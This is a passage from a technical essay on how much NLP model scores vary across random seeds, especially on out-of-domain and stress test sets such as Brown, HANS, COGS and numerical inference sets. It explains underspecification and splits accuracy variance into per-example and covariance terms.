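Liu and Zeldes explain that they averaged some scores over three runs instead of five because five runs of every model were hard to justify financially and environmentally. They had about 20 models to train, and their parser uses a pretrained network with 110 million weights. They kept five runs for baselines and for surprising results, such as a 0.3-point gain in nuclearity from pretraining on GUM. That is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it doesn't explain why they left out standard deviations, since they had individual run scores and used them in a significance test.

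Some papers report a spread for only part of their results. *AMR Parsing with Causal Hierarchical Attention and Pointers* (2023) averages three seeds on two standard benchmarks and three out-of-domain sets, but gives the standard deviation only when scores are close. This helps readers judge close results, but they can't compare the spread between test sets. *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?* (2022) gives standard deviations of 0.20 to 1.17 points for three entity taggers, calculated over ten random data splits rather than ten seeds.

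*Supertagging the Long Tail with Tree-Structured Decoding of Complex Categories* (2020) reports standard deviations for every CCG supertagger on the WSJ but none on Wikipedia or on the Parallel Meaning Bank, a mixed collection that includes literary and biblical text. On the WSJ, the best tagger that builds categories piece by piece was 0.13 points behind the best one that picks them from a list, and typical standard deviations were 0.05 to 0.2. On Wikipedia, the gap was 0.08 points, or about three words out of 4,151. The paper describes the gap on frequent categories as within the standard deviation both in and out of domain, but readers can check only the in-domain claim because the out-of-domain standard deviations are not reported.

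The same paper shows that the in-domain spread is concentrated in rare categories. Standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.20 points for categories that occur at least 100 times in the training data and 0.5 to 5.3 points for those that occur one to nine times, though the test set has only 107 words in the latter group. Words with these rare or unseen categories make up about 0.2% of the WSJ test set and 1.6% of the Parallel Meaning Bank, so random variation on them could affect scores more on the Parallel Meaning Bank.

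### A paper with both spreads

He and Choi (2019), in *Establishing Strong Baselines for the New Decade*, report standard deviations for both in-domain and out-of-domain test sets. Their task is semantic dependency parsing, which links words by meaning and, unlike ordinary dependency parsing, lets a word have several heads or none. They trained on WSJ text and tested on another WSJ section and part of the Brown corpus. Three annotation schemes, DM, PAS and PSD, cover the same sentences. He and Choi trained every model three times, and the table gives F1 and the standard deviation over those runs for seven of their nine comparisons.

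| Model | Scheme | WSJ | Brown | Brown spread ÷ WSJ spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word embeddings, no BERT | DM | 92.48 ± 0.03 | 86.98 ± 0.10 | 3.3 |
| BERT only | DM | 94.37 ± 0.05 | 90.49 ± 0.16 | 3.2 |
| BERT only | PAS | 96.03 ± 0.04 | 94.31 ± 0.07 | 1.8 |
| BERT only | PSD | 86.59 ± 0.11 | 79.31 ± 0.18 | 1.6 |
| Word embeddings and BERT | DM | 94.58 ± 0.05 | 90.86 ± 0.15 | 3.0 |
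| Word embeddings and BERT | PAS | 96.13 ± 0.01 | 94.38 ± 0.06 | 6.0 |
| Word embeddings and BERT | PSD | 86.80 ± 0.17 | 79.48 ± 0.01 | 0.1 |

The standard deviation is larger on Brown than on the WSJ in six of the seven pairs, and the median ratio is 3. The average standard deviations are much closer, at 0.07 points on the WSJ and 0.10 on Brown, because the one exception has the largest WSJ standard deviation.

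These figures are weak evidence because each standard deviation comes from only three runs. Even if the true spreads were equal and the scores independent, two such standard deviations would differ by a factor of three or more about 20% of the time. If the Brown figure were equally likely to be the larger or the smaller in each pair, at least six of seven pairs would favour Brown about 6% of the time. The standard deviation of 0.01 on Brown in the last row almost certainly means that three scores happened to land close together, not that this parser is seventeen times as stable on fiction and essays as on news.

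The DM rows are the most convincing because three separately trained systems all show a ratio of about 3. Test set size doesn't explain the difference either, since the WSJ and Brown sets both have about 32,000 words. Out-of-domain spread is therefore probably 1.5 to 3 times in-domain spread for this task, though a repeat with 20 runs could well give a different factor.

Even the largest of these spreads is small beside the loss in average score. On DM, the parser with only BERT scores 3.88 points lower on Brown than on the WSJ, and its spread on Brown is 0.16. Every run will lose several points, so which run a user gets hardly matters. The spread does matter for comparing systems. Adding word embeddings to BERT raised the DM score by 0.21 points on the WSJ and by 0.37 on Brown. The gain on Brown is larger but less certain, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.13 there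 and 0.04 on the WSJ.

He and Choi did not test part-of-speech taggers out of domain, but their separate scores for words that never appear in the training data also offer indirect evidence. For the four English taggers that use BERT, the standard deviation was 0.02 to 0.06 points over all words and 0.22 to 0.32 on unseen words. For the three Chinese taggers, it was 0.15 to 0.26 over all words and 0.55 to 0.91 on unseen words. Some of the extra variation is due to sample size, since unseen words are a small part of the test set.

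This evidence doesn't include constituency parsers on MCTB, entity taggers on new domains or language-model parsers. The data are better for natural language inference, which the next section covers.

### What the missing figures hide

Liu and Zeldes' experiment with left-out genres is a good case for seeing what a reader loses. Each of their averages covers three runs, so if the standard deviation between runs is s, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

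s × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.82 s

With so few runs, a difference must be at least about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If the run-to-run standard deviation s is 0.2 points, the threshold is 0.45 points, and the change in span score is significant for seven of the eight genres. If s is 1 point, the threshold is 2.3 points, and the change is significant only for how-to guides. Both values of s are plausible for a discourse parser on unfamiliar text. If s is 0.2, the parser really does get slightly better on news when news is missing from its training data, which would be odd and worth investigating. If s is 1, that improvement is small enough to be run-to-run variation and needs no other explanation.

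A smaller gap can be impossible to interpret. *Dependency Graph Parsing as Sequence Labeling* (2024) lists out-of-domain scores for several ways of turning a semantic graph into tags, and the best two score 93.18 and 93.12 on PAS, with no spreads reported. If the parsers vary as much on this text as He and Choi's did (0.06 to 0.07 points), the difference is about one standard deviation of a single run. *Semantic Role Labeling as Dependency Parsing* (2021) averages four seeds on the WSJ and Brown, which makes each mean more stable, but it reports no spread to show how much the runs vary.

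When papers don't report standard deviations, it is harder to spot score differences that have nothing to do with seeds. Cui and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both list scores for an earlier parser, by Kitaev and Klein, on the same MCTB domains. The two papers agree to within 0.01 on the WSJ (95.72 and 95.73) and exactly on dialogue (86.30), but on forum posts one lists 86.29 and the other 87.04. A change to the forum test trees or to the scoring seems a better explanation than a new training run, because a retrained parser would rarely repeat its dialogue score to two decimal places. A reader who didn't know the usual spread on forum posts might still attribute the 0.75-point difference to retraining, whereas a reported standard deviation of, say, 0.1 would have made that explanation look doubtful immediately.

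## Models that agree in domain and disagree outside it

The best out-of-domain figures for parsers come from only three runs per system. The evidence for natural language inference is much better, with up to 100 runs of a single learning approach. Those runs scored almost the same on text like the training text, but differed by more than 60 points on some stress-set examples.

### One hundred copies of BERT

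MNLI is a large dataset for natural language inference with text from several genres. Each pair of sentences has one of three labels: entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction (the first rules out the second) or neutral (neither). For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me".

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI for three epochs each, varying only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. They tested the models on MNLI's 9,815-example development set, which no run had trained on, because the official test labels are not public.

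Accuracy there ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, any two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of examples. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 examples and wrong on 526.

The team then tested the same 100 models on HANS, a stress set that detects the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second.

The table shows accuracy on the five kinds of sentence pair in which this word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Chance accuracy is still 50%, because McCoy and colleagues counted "contradiction" and "neutral" as one answer on HANS.

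| Kind of pair | First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
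| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

MNLI scores spanned a range of 1.2 points over 100 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. The standard deviation on swapped subjects and objects is about 70 times as large. One run got every swap wrong and another got about two thirds of them right, although both would have looked equally good on MNLI.

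Every run got at least 93% right on the HANS pairs with full word overlap in which the second sentence does follow from the first, so the better runs weren't just answering "no" more often. But even the best runs were not good at telling a subject from an object, which is basic grammar. Their 66% is only modestly above chance.

Earlier studies had found similar variation in artificial tasks, where the training data left out certain kinds of example on purpose. McCoy and colleagues cite one by Weber and colleagues (2018), in which 50 copies of a network learned to replace symbols. All of them scored above 99% on test data like the training data, but their scores on the most variable of the other test sets ranged from close to 0% to over 90%. MNLI was not designed to leave out examples, so the result for BERT is more worrying for ordinary practice.

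### Failures that every run shares

In the passive row, the 100 runs have a mean score of 1%, a standard deviation of 1 point, and a best score of 4%. The standard deviation is small because every run fails on these examples.

HANS also has passive pairs in which the second sentence does follow from the first, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". Every run scored at least 99% on those. Together, the two results mean that the models answered "entailment" to nearly every passive pair, regardless of who did what to whom.

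Several other kinds of sentence pairs show the same pattern. No run scored above 2% on pairs like "The senators paid in the office danced" and "The senators paid in the office", where the first sentence does not imply the second because someone else paid the senators. No run scored above 3% on pairs like "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" and "The athletes saw the author".

A small spread shows that runs are consistent, which is a different thing from being correct. There is also an arithmetical reason to read a standard deviation alongside its mean, because a score near 0% or 100% has little room to vary. If the mean accuracy is m, written as a fraction, the standard deviation can't be larger than

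√( m × (1 − m) )

That limit is about 10 points for a mean of 1% and about 39 points for a mean of 19%.

One run of BERT would have been enough to discover the problem with passives, and anyone repeating the experiment would have found it too. But one run would have been nearly useless for judging how this approach handles swapped subjects and objects. Depending on the run, a researcher might have concluded that BERT had some grasp of syntax or none.

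There were 526 MNLI examples that every run got wrong. Some probably have bad labels, and others need world knowledge or counting. McCoy and colleagues had no explanation for a few, including the pair "Clearly, yes" and "Obviously, the answer is yes".

### Eight models on fifteen test sets

All 100 runs used one version of BERT. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, tested whether other models behave the same way. They trained eight models with ten seeds each on MNLI combined with SNLI, an older inference dataset, and scored them on three standard test sets and twelve sets built to probe particular abilities. The table shows the mean accuracy and standard deviation for three of the models. ESIM predates BERT, and RoBERTa is a variant of BERT pretrained on ten times as much data.

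| Test set | ESIM | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI, same genres as training | 77.38 ± 0.32 | 84.72 ± 0.24 | 90.04 ± 0.17 |
| MNLI, other genres | 77.03 ± 0.18 | 84.89 ± 0.20 | 89.99 ± 0.15 |
| Quantities, real text | 55.87 ± 1.01 | 60.33 ± 0.63 | 66.11 ± 0.55 |
| Quantities, synthetic | 22.89 ± 0.94 | 39.44 ± 3.29 | 58.34 ± 4.13 |
| Numerical stress set | 21.02 ± 1.00 | 39.02 ± 3.76 | 61.27 ± 5.25 |
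| HANS | 49.89 ± 0.15 | 62.31 ± 1.51 | 75.90 ± 0.99 |

The test sets differ in size, and scores on small sets are naturally noisier. To allow for this, Zhou and colleagues adjusted each standard deviation and expressed it as a multiple of the one on in-domain MNLI:

adjusted ratio = (SD on the set / SD on MNLI) × √( size of the set / size of MNLI )

RoBERTa-large had a run-to-run standard deviation of 5.25 on the numerical stress set and 0.17 on MNLI, a ratio of about 31. Adjusting for the stress set's smaller size (7,596 examples to MNLI's 9,815) multiplies the ratio by 0.88, giving about 27. This was the largest ratio for any model on any set.

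Only the second row of the table uses MNLI text from genres missing from the MNLI training data, which makes it an out-of-domain test set in the usual sense. Its adjusted ratio was between 0.48 and 2.00 for all eight models, so the spread was about the same as in domain. Every model's average accuracy was within 0.4 points of its in-domain accuracy, whereas parsers usually lose several points or more on a new genre. This set is therefore a mild test, and stable scores on it don't guarantee stable scores on harder real text.

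The two sets that test reasoning about quantities make a better comparison. One uses real text, such as news and Reddit posts, and the other uses controlled synthetic examples. BERT-base did badly on both, but its adjusted ratio was 1.03 on the real text and 13.17 on the synthetic examples. Across the eight models, the ratios were 1.0 to 2.4 on the real text and 2.7 to 22.7 on the synthetic set. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't make a test set unstable. Zhou and colleagues attribute the instability mainly to close similarity among a set's examples, which the next section explains.

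More accurate models were not reliably more stable. RoBERTa-large had the smallest standard deviation of the three models in domain but the largest on the numerical set. ESIM had the smallest on both the numerical set and HANS, but it scored only 21% on the numerical set and 50%, which is chance, on HANS. Its HANS scores were probably consistent because it gave nearly every pair the same answer.

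BERT-base's standard deviation of 1.51 points on HANS is compatible with the 17 points that McCoy and colleagues found, because Zhou and colleagues averaged over the whole set. Only one of HANS's six main categories varied a lot in McCoy and colleagues' runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the categories are equally large, that category alone gives the overall score a standard deviation of 12 / 6 = 2 points. The overall HANS score can therefore look fairly stable while the score on the part that tests for the word-overlap shortcut varies widely.

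The problem also affects reading comprehension, where a model marks the words in a passage that answer a question and is scored by F1. BERT-base scored 87.16 ± 0.13 on SQuAD, the standard dataset, and 63.70 ± 0.57 on a version with a misleading sentence added to each passage. Its adjusted ratio was 2.61, much lower than on the synthetic inference sets.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce the instability by changing how they chose checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, but this didn't reliably make the runs agree. Researchers normally keep the checkpoint that scores best on in-domain data. The team instead chose BERT-base checkpoints using 80% of each stress set and tested them on the remaining 20%. On the numerical set, this raised mean accuracy from 41.1% to 48.2% and lowered the standard deviation from 3.49 to 2.64. On another stress set, which adds distracting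 words to the sentences, mean accuracy rose from 59.9% to 66.0%, but the standard deviation also rose, from 0.88 to 2.70.

### A different pretraining seed

In all of these experiments, every run of a given pretrained model started from the same published copy. McCoy and colleagues guessed that their runs would have varied even more if they had also repeated the pretraining. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They pretrained BERT-large five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI, producing 100 models.

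The models again scored nearly the same on standard data, with accuracies of 83.4% to 84.4% on the genres in MNLI's training set and 83.8% to 84.7% on MNLI genres outside it. Their scores varied much more on HANS and on stress tests with spelling errors, negations and numerical reasoning. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification because several different solutions fit the training data and score equally well in domain.

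To see how much of the variation came from pretraining, they computed an F statistic (unrelated to F1), which compares the variance between the five pretrained copies with the variance among fine-tunings of the same copy. F would be about 1 if the pretraining seed made no difference. With 20 fine-tunings per copy, (F − 1) / 20 estimates the ratio of pretraining-seed variance to fine-tuning-seed variance, shown in the third column below. The last column is the rank correlation between models' accuracy on each set and their in-domain accuracy.

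| Test set | F | Pretraining variance ÷ fine-tuning variance | Rank correlation with in-domain MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI, same genres as training | 1.71 | 0.04 | |
| MNLI, other genres | 20.18 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Spelling errors | 25.11 | 1.21 | 0.40 |
| Negation | 19.62 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.02 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| HANS | 4.95 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The pretraining seed had almost no effect on in-domain accuracy, but it mattered about as much as the fine-tuning seed on spelling errors, negation and MNLI's other genres. Five pretrainings are too few to measure its effect precisely, and D'Amour and colleagues warn that the assumptions of a formal F test probably don't hold here.

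Given these rank correlations, choosing the best model on MNLI barely helps to find the best one on HANS. The stress sets were also mostly weak predictors of each other. For example, a model that scored well on negation was only slightly more likely to do well on HANS (rank correlation about 0.1). So a team can't find a generally robust model by testing on only one stress set.

### How far the seed moves a measure of gender bias

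D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether models with similar accuracy share the same social stereotypes. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. For each occupation, such as doctor, they compared a model's score for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its score for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". They then correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. A correlation of 0 means the differences don't follow the employment statistics, and 1 means they follow them perfectly.

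The 100 models performed about equally well on the task itself, but the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, and the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work comparing different types of system on the same measure found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55, so changing only the seeds changed the measure about as much as changing the type of system. Accuracy and bias were barely related, which suggests that a model can be accurate without relying heavily on the stereotypes.

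StereoSet, a benchmark that measures whether language models prefer stereotyped completions, gave a similar result without any fine-tuning. The five pretrained copies had overall scores up to 3.35 points apart, more than the gap between the first and sixth models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, even though those six differed in size, design and training data.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) provide a firmer estimate in *The MultiBERTs* because they pretrained BERT-base 25 times. Few groups could do the same, since each pretraining took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. The team published all 25 models so that others could use them without repeating the pretraining.

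Five pronoun classifiers were trained on top of each copy of the model, leaving the copy's weights unchanged. On Winogender, a set of template sentences about 60 occupations, accuracy was 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

Some of that range could come from the classifiers. To check, Sellam and colleagues averaged the five scores for each pretrained copy, and the 25 averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. They then averaged random sets of five scores, regardless of copy, and got a standard deviation of 0.05. If the choice of pretrained copy didn't matter, the two figures would be about the same.

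The two figures also allow a rough split of the variance. Let B be the variance due to the pretraining seed and W the variance between classifiers trained on the same copy. Averaging five classifiers on one copy reduces only W, while averaging five random scores reduces both:

B + W / 5 = 0.11²

(B + W) / 5 = 0.05²

Solving these gives B of about 0.012 and W of about 0.0005, so nearly all the variance would come from pretraining. Both inputs are rounded, so the exact share is uncertain, but B is about twice W even in the least favourable case.

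Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more classifiers on each of a few copies, and the average bias correlation was 0.37 for the copy with seed 0 and 0.57 for the copy with seed 1. This difference of 0.20 is larger than the effect of a method designed to reduce the bias, which lowered the correlation by 0.16 on average over the 25 copies. The method continues the pretraining on text in which a program has randomly swapped gendered pronouns.

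Suppose a team applied the method to seed 1 and compared the result with an untreated seed 0. With an average reduction in bias, the treated model would score 0.41 and the untreated one 0.37, so a method that works would appear to make the bias worse. Sellam and colleagues avoided this by comparing each copy before and after treatment.

The pretraining seed also affected their results on HANS. On pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretrained copy. Two models fine-tuned from the same copy gave the same answer on 88.3% of these pairs, compared with 81.9% for two models from different copies. On MNLI, the figures were 93.6% and 90.1%.

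### Semantic parsing with unfamiliar combinations

The same split between steady in-domain scores and unsteady stress scores appears in semantic parsing, where a model turns a sentence into a formula for its meaning. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a benchmark for this task from an artificial grammar of English. For "A cat smiled", the correct output is

cat(x1) AND smile.agent(x2, x1)

This means that x1 is a cat and x2 is a smiling event whose agent (doer) is x1. An output counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

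COGS has an ordinary test set and a generalization set of 21,000 sentences that cover 21 kinds of new combination. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the model must then handle it as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Kim and Linzen trained three types of network from scratch, with five seeds each.

| Network | Test accuracy | Generalization accuracy | Standard deviation on generalization |
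| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer (the design behind BERT) | 96% | 35% | 6 points |
| LSTM, reading left to right | 99% | 32% | 6 points |
| LSTM, reading in both directions | 99% | 16% | 8 points |

The standard deviation on the ordinary test set was at most 1 point for all three. A Transformer with about five times as many weights did worse, with a mean generalization accuracy of 20% and a standard deviation of 26 points. Accuracy can't go below zero, so a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that one or two of the five runs scored far above the rest, and the mean describes none of the runs well.

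Results on some of the 21 kinds were consistent across runs. All five Transformers scored close to 100% on turning verbs they had seen only in the active voice into passives. Accuracy was consistently zero or close to it on all three kinds that require a new sentence structure as well as a new combination of words. For instance, the training data had phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and no network could interpret them as subjects. The networks also failed on clauses nested more deeply than in training, usually by ending the formula too early. Accuracy was just as low on one kind with a familiar structure, in which a name that appeared in training only as an isolated word ("Paula") became the object of a sentence. The Transformers also scored about 0% on two other kinds with familiar structures.

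Later work raised the average a great deal without changing the basic design. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) reports 81% with Transformers, stable over several seeds, after changes to training settings such as a constant learning rate. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021) reports 78.4% after changes to parts of the design. The first paper also shows that the original setup was fragile, because changing the seed from 1 to 2 in Kim and Linzen's published code cut accuracy to 2.5%. Much of the original spread therefore came from the training settings, and a large spread across seeds is not a fixed property of an architecture.

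These higher scores don't mean the structural failures had gone away. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) points out that 18 of the 21 kinds test new words in familiar structures and only three test new structures. A model could therefore score 86% (18/21) while getting every structural example wrong. The newer SLOG benchmark adds 17 structural kinds to make up for this, and the same paper describes it as the current standard test.

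Almost all the models tested in *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) scored above 99% on the COGS development set but between 10% and 70% on the generalization set, so the development set gives very little help in choosing between them. One method scored from 54% to 73% over ten seeds. If those scores were normally distributed, the standard deviation would be about 6 points, the same as for Kim and Linzen's Transformer.

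The same work found that some seeds did better than others under several training methods, and it recommends using the same set of seeds for every method. This makes sense only when the methods use the same network, because a seed then produces the same starting weights for every method.

A failure that repeats across runs can also come partly from the test. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that COGS scores depend strongly on details of how its formulas are written that have nothing to do with meaning. Some of the near-zero results may therefore reflect difficulty with the notation. More seeds would not have revealed this, since every run had to produce the same notation.

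## Why the spread is larger on some out-of-domain tests

Scores on some tests vary widely between runs for two reasons. Several rules can fit the training data, so different runs learn different ones. Many test examples can also depend on the same rule, so a run tends to get most of them right or most of them wrong. A formula separates the second effect from ordinary noise and helps explain why scores on some very unfamiliar test sets are still steady.

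### Two rules that fit the same training data

Suppose a team trains a part-of-speech tagger on ordinary news sentences, and the tagger has to find the proper nouns. It could do this by looking for a capital letter in the middle of a sentence, or by looking at the neighbouring words, such as a "Mr." just before the name. In news sentences the two rules nearly always give the same answer, so the training error is about equal whichever one the network learns. The random starting weights and the order of the examples then determine which rule it learns.

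Suppose half the runs learn to rely on capital letters and the other half on context, and both kinds score 97% on unseen news sentences. In headlines like "Chicken Chains Ruffled By Loss of Customers", almost every word has a capital letter, so the two rules give different answers. If the runs that rely on capitals score 40% on headlines and the runs that rely on context score 90%, the mean is 65% and the standard deviation is 25 points. Real networks often learn a mixture of rules, so their scores tend to fill the range between the extremes.

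This is underspecification, and it doesn't need a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues show it in a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease and the number of days D for which that person is infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

so early case counts reveal only this difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. In this model the two diseases later diverge, with about 30% of the population infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. In the team's simulations, the starting guess for D determined which solution the fitting procedure found, and some pairs of solutions had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

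In an example from genetics, they used real data to build 1,000 simple linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together in groups, so each model used a different variant from each group. The models were about equally accurate on British people like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two populations was only 0.135.

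### Why the spread counts as evidence

A model can also fail on new data because the training data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions judged cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training photographs, so any model that was as accurate as possible on them would have used it. Retraining with another seed would give the same defect.

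*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al.) argues that two kinds of out-of-domain failure look different across seeds. When the training data favour a bad rule, all runs should get worse by a similar amount. When the data don't determine which rule a model learns, some runs do much worse than others. A large spread is therefore a sign of underspecification, while a lower average alone is not. The paper looks for three signs of underspecification: a spread that is large compared with the in-domain one, stress scores that in-domain scores predict poorly, and differences between runs that are too systematic to be sampling noise.

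A small spread doesn't show that the training data settled which rule a model should learn. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by McCoy and two co-authors, who trained 100 copies of each of six network architectures on an artificial dataset that fitted two rules equally well. With some architectures, nearly every copy chose the same rule, while with others, some copies strongly preferred one rule and some the other. The training data were ambiguous in every case, but some architectures had a built-in preference that hid the ambiguity. A similar preference could explain why all 100 BERT runs failed on HANS's passive sentences. D'Amour and colleagues accept that changing only the seed underestimates underspecification.

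### Splitting the variance of an accuracy score

Zhou and colleagues worked out how much of the spread comes from examples that change together. For each test example i, let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets it right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Accuracy on N examples is then

accuracy = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N) / N

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which gives

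variance of accuracy = (1/N²) × sum of Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) × sum of Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) over all pairs

The variances and covariances here are over seeds. The first term comes from examples whose results change from run to run. The second is positive if runs that get one example right tend to get others right too.

If a test has two examples and each is answered correctly in half of all runs, each example's score has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the two scores are independent, the variance of accuracy is (0.25 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.125. If the examples are always right or wrong together, the covariance of their scores is also 0.25, and the variance of accuracy doubles to 0.25. If exactly one of them is right in every run, the covariance is −0.25 and accuracy is always 50%, so its variance is zero.

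If a test has 1,000 examples and the model gets each one right in half its runs, the individual variances add up to 250. If the examples are also independent, the variance of accuracy is 250 / 1,000² = 0.00025. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.0158, or 1.6 points.

Suppose instead that every pair has a correlation of 0.1. The covariance of a pair is then 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and there are 499,500 pairs. The second term is

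2 × 499,500 × 0.025 / 1,000² = 0.02498

The total variance is 0.0252, so the standard deviation is 15.9 points, ten times what it would be if the examples were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.1 is weak, but there are so many pairs of examples that their covariances make up most of the variance.

A larger test set of the same kind would not help much, as the same calculation shows for other sizes.

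| Examples | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation with correlation 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 15.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 15.8 |

### The measured split

Zhou and colleagues estimated both terms for BERT-base from ten runs. The table gives the square root of each term, in accuracy points, so you combine them by adding their squares. I calculated the last column from the rounded figures in the other columns.

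| Test set | Examples | Total standard deviation | From single examples | From pairs | Share of variance from pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI, same genres as training | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 44% |
| MNLI, other genres | 9,832 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 20% |
| SICK (descriptions of images and videos) | 9,841 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 77% |
| Quantities, real text | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 22% |
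| Quantities, synthetic | 8,318 | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 | over 99% |
| Numerical stress set | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 | over 99% |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 | over 99% |

If HANS examples had varied independently, BERT's score would have had a standard deviation of 0.10 points instead of 1.51. Across all fifteen test sets that the team used, the part from individual examples ranged from 0.10 to 0.59 points, while the part from covariances between pairs of examples ranged from 0.06 to 3.74. The covariances therefore account for almost all of the difference between steady and unsteady test sets.

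The average correlation between examples, computed as the average covariance divided by the average variance, is only about 0.0001 for MNLI, 0.008 for HANS and 0.017 for the numerical stress set. HANS has about 450 million pairs of examples, so even a correlation of 0.008 is enough to raise the standard deviation fifteenfold.

### Accuracy, test size and templates

Some of the extra spread has simpler causes than underspecification. One is that scores have more room to vary when they are far from 0% and 100%, as the previous section showed. In McCoy and colleagues' results, every kind of HANS pair with a standard deviation above 10 points had a mean between 19% and 45%. A mean away from 0% and 100% allows a large spread but doesn't guarantee one. Pairs with swapped subjects and objects had a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points, while pairs like "The tourists said that the lawyer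 saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker" had a mean of 17% and a standard deviation of 8 points.

Small test sets also give noisier scores. BERT's standard deviation on the real text about quantities was nearly three times its standard deviation on MNLI, but most of it came from variation on individual examples. If the test set had as many examples as MNLI, that part would fall from 0.59 to about 0.22 points, close to MNLI's 0.18.

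The adjusted ratios in the previous section correct each standard deviation for the size of the test set. Zhou and colleagues note that this correction assumes independent predictions, so it applies only to the first term of the formula. HANS has three times as many examples as MNLI, and the correction raises its ratio for BERT-base from about 6 to about 11. But nearly all of the HANS spread comes from covariance between pairs of predictions and wouldn't shrink with more examples of the same kind, so the uncorrected ratio of about 6 is the better figure.

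D'Amour and colleagues checked whether test-set size could explain the larger spread in two medical studies with ten runs each. One system detected eye disease in retinal photographs, and its scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. That test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary one, but the extra spread was still significant in a statistical test that accounted for the difference in size (p = 0.007). The other system classified skin conditions, and its accuracy seemed to vary more within some skin types. The team shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation groups of the same sizes would show by chance. Chance could explain the spread for three of the four types they tested. The fourth, with 798 images, had a p-value of 0.03, which is weak evidence after four tests.

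The third cause is the way people build stress sets. The sentences in HANS come from templates, so hundreds of examples differ only in their nouns and verbs. Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlation between every pair of examples and found clear blocks matching the templates in HANS, but uniformly low correlations in MNLI. If the thirty kinds of HANS example are equally common, changing the answer on one whole kind moves a run's overall score by 3.3 points.

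Examples can also move together without sharing a template. The pair with the highest covariance in HANS was:

- "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited", which implies "The author encouraged the lawyer".
- "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager", which does not imply "The senators supported the manager".

Their covariance was 0.278, the highest possible for ten runs when dividing by n − 1, so BERT must have got both right in five runs and both wrong in the other five. The correct answers are opposite, so a general tendency to answer "entailment" can't explain this pattern.

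Templates cause a large spread only if runs differ in how they handle the rule that the templates test. Break NLI, another set in the same study, consists of sentence pairs made by swapping single words. BERT-base scored 95.5% on it with a standard deviation of only 0.38 points.

### Does spread grow with distance from the training text?

He and Choi's semantic parsers usually varied more on Brown than on the WSJ, but evidence from other tasks doesn't support a general rule that spread grows as text becomes less familiar. BERT-base scored 27.6 points lower on SICK than on MNLI, yet its standard deviation on SICK was only 0.35 points.

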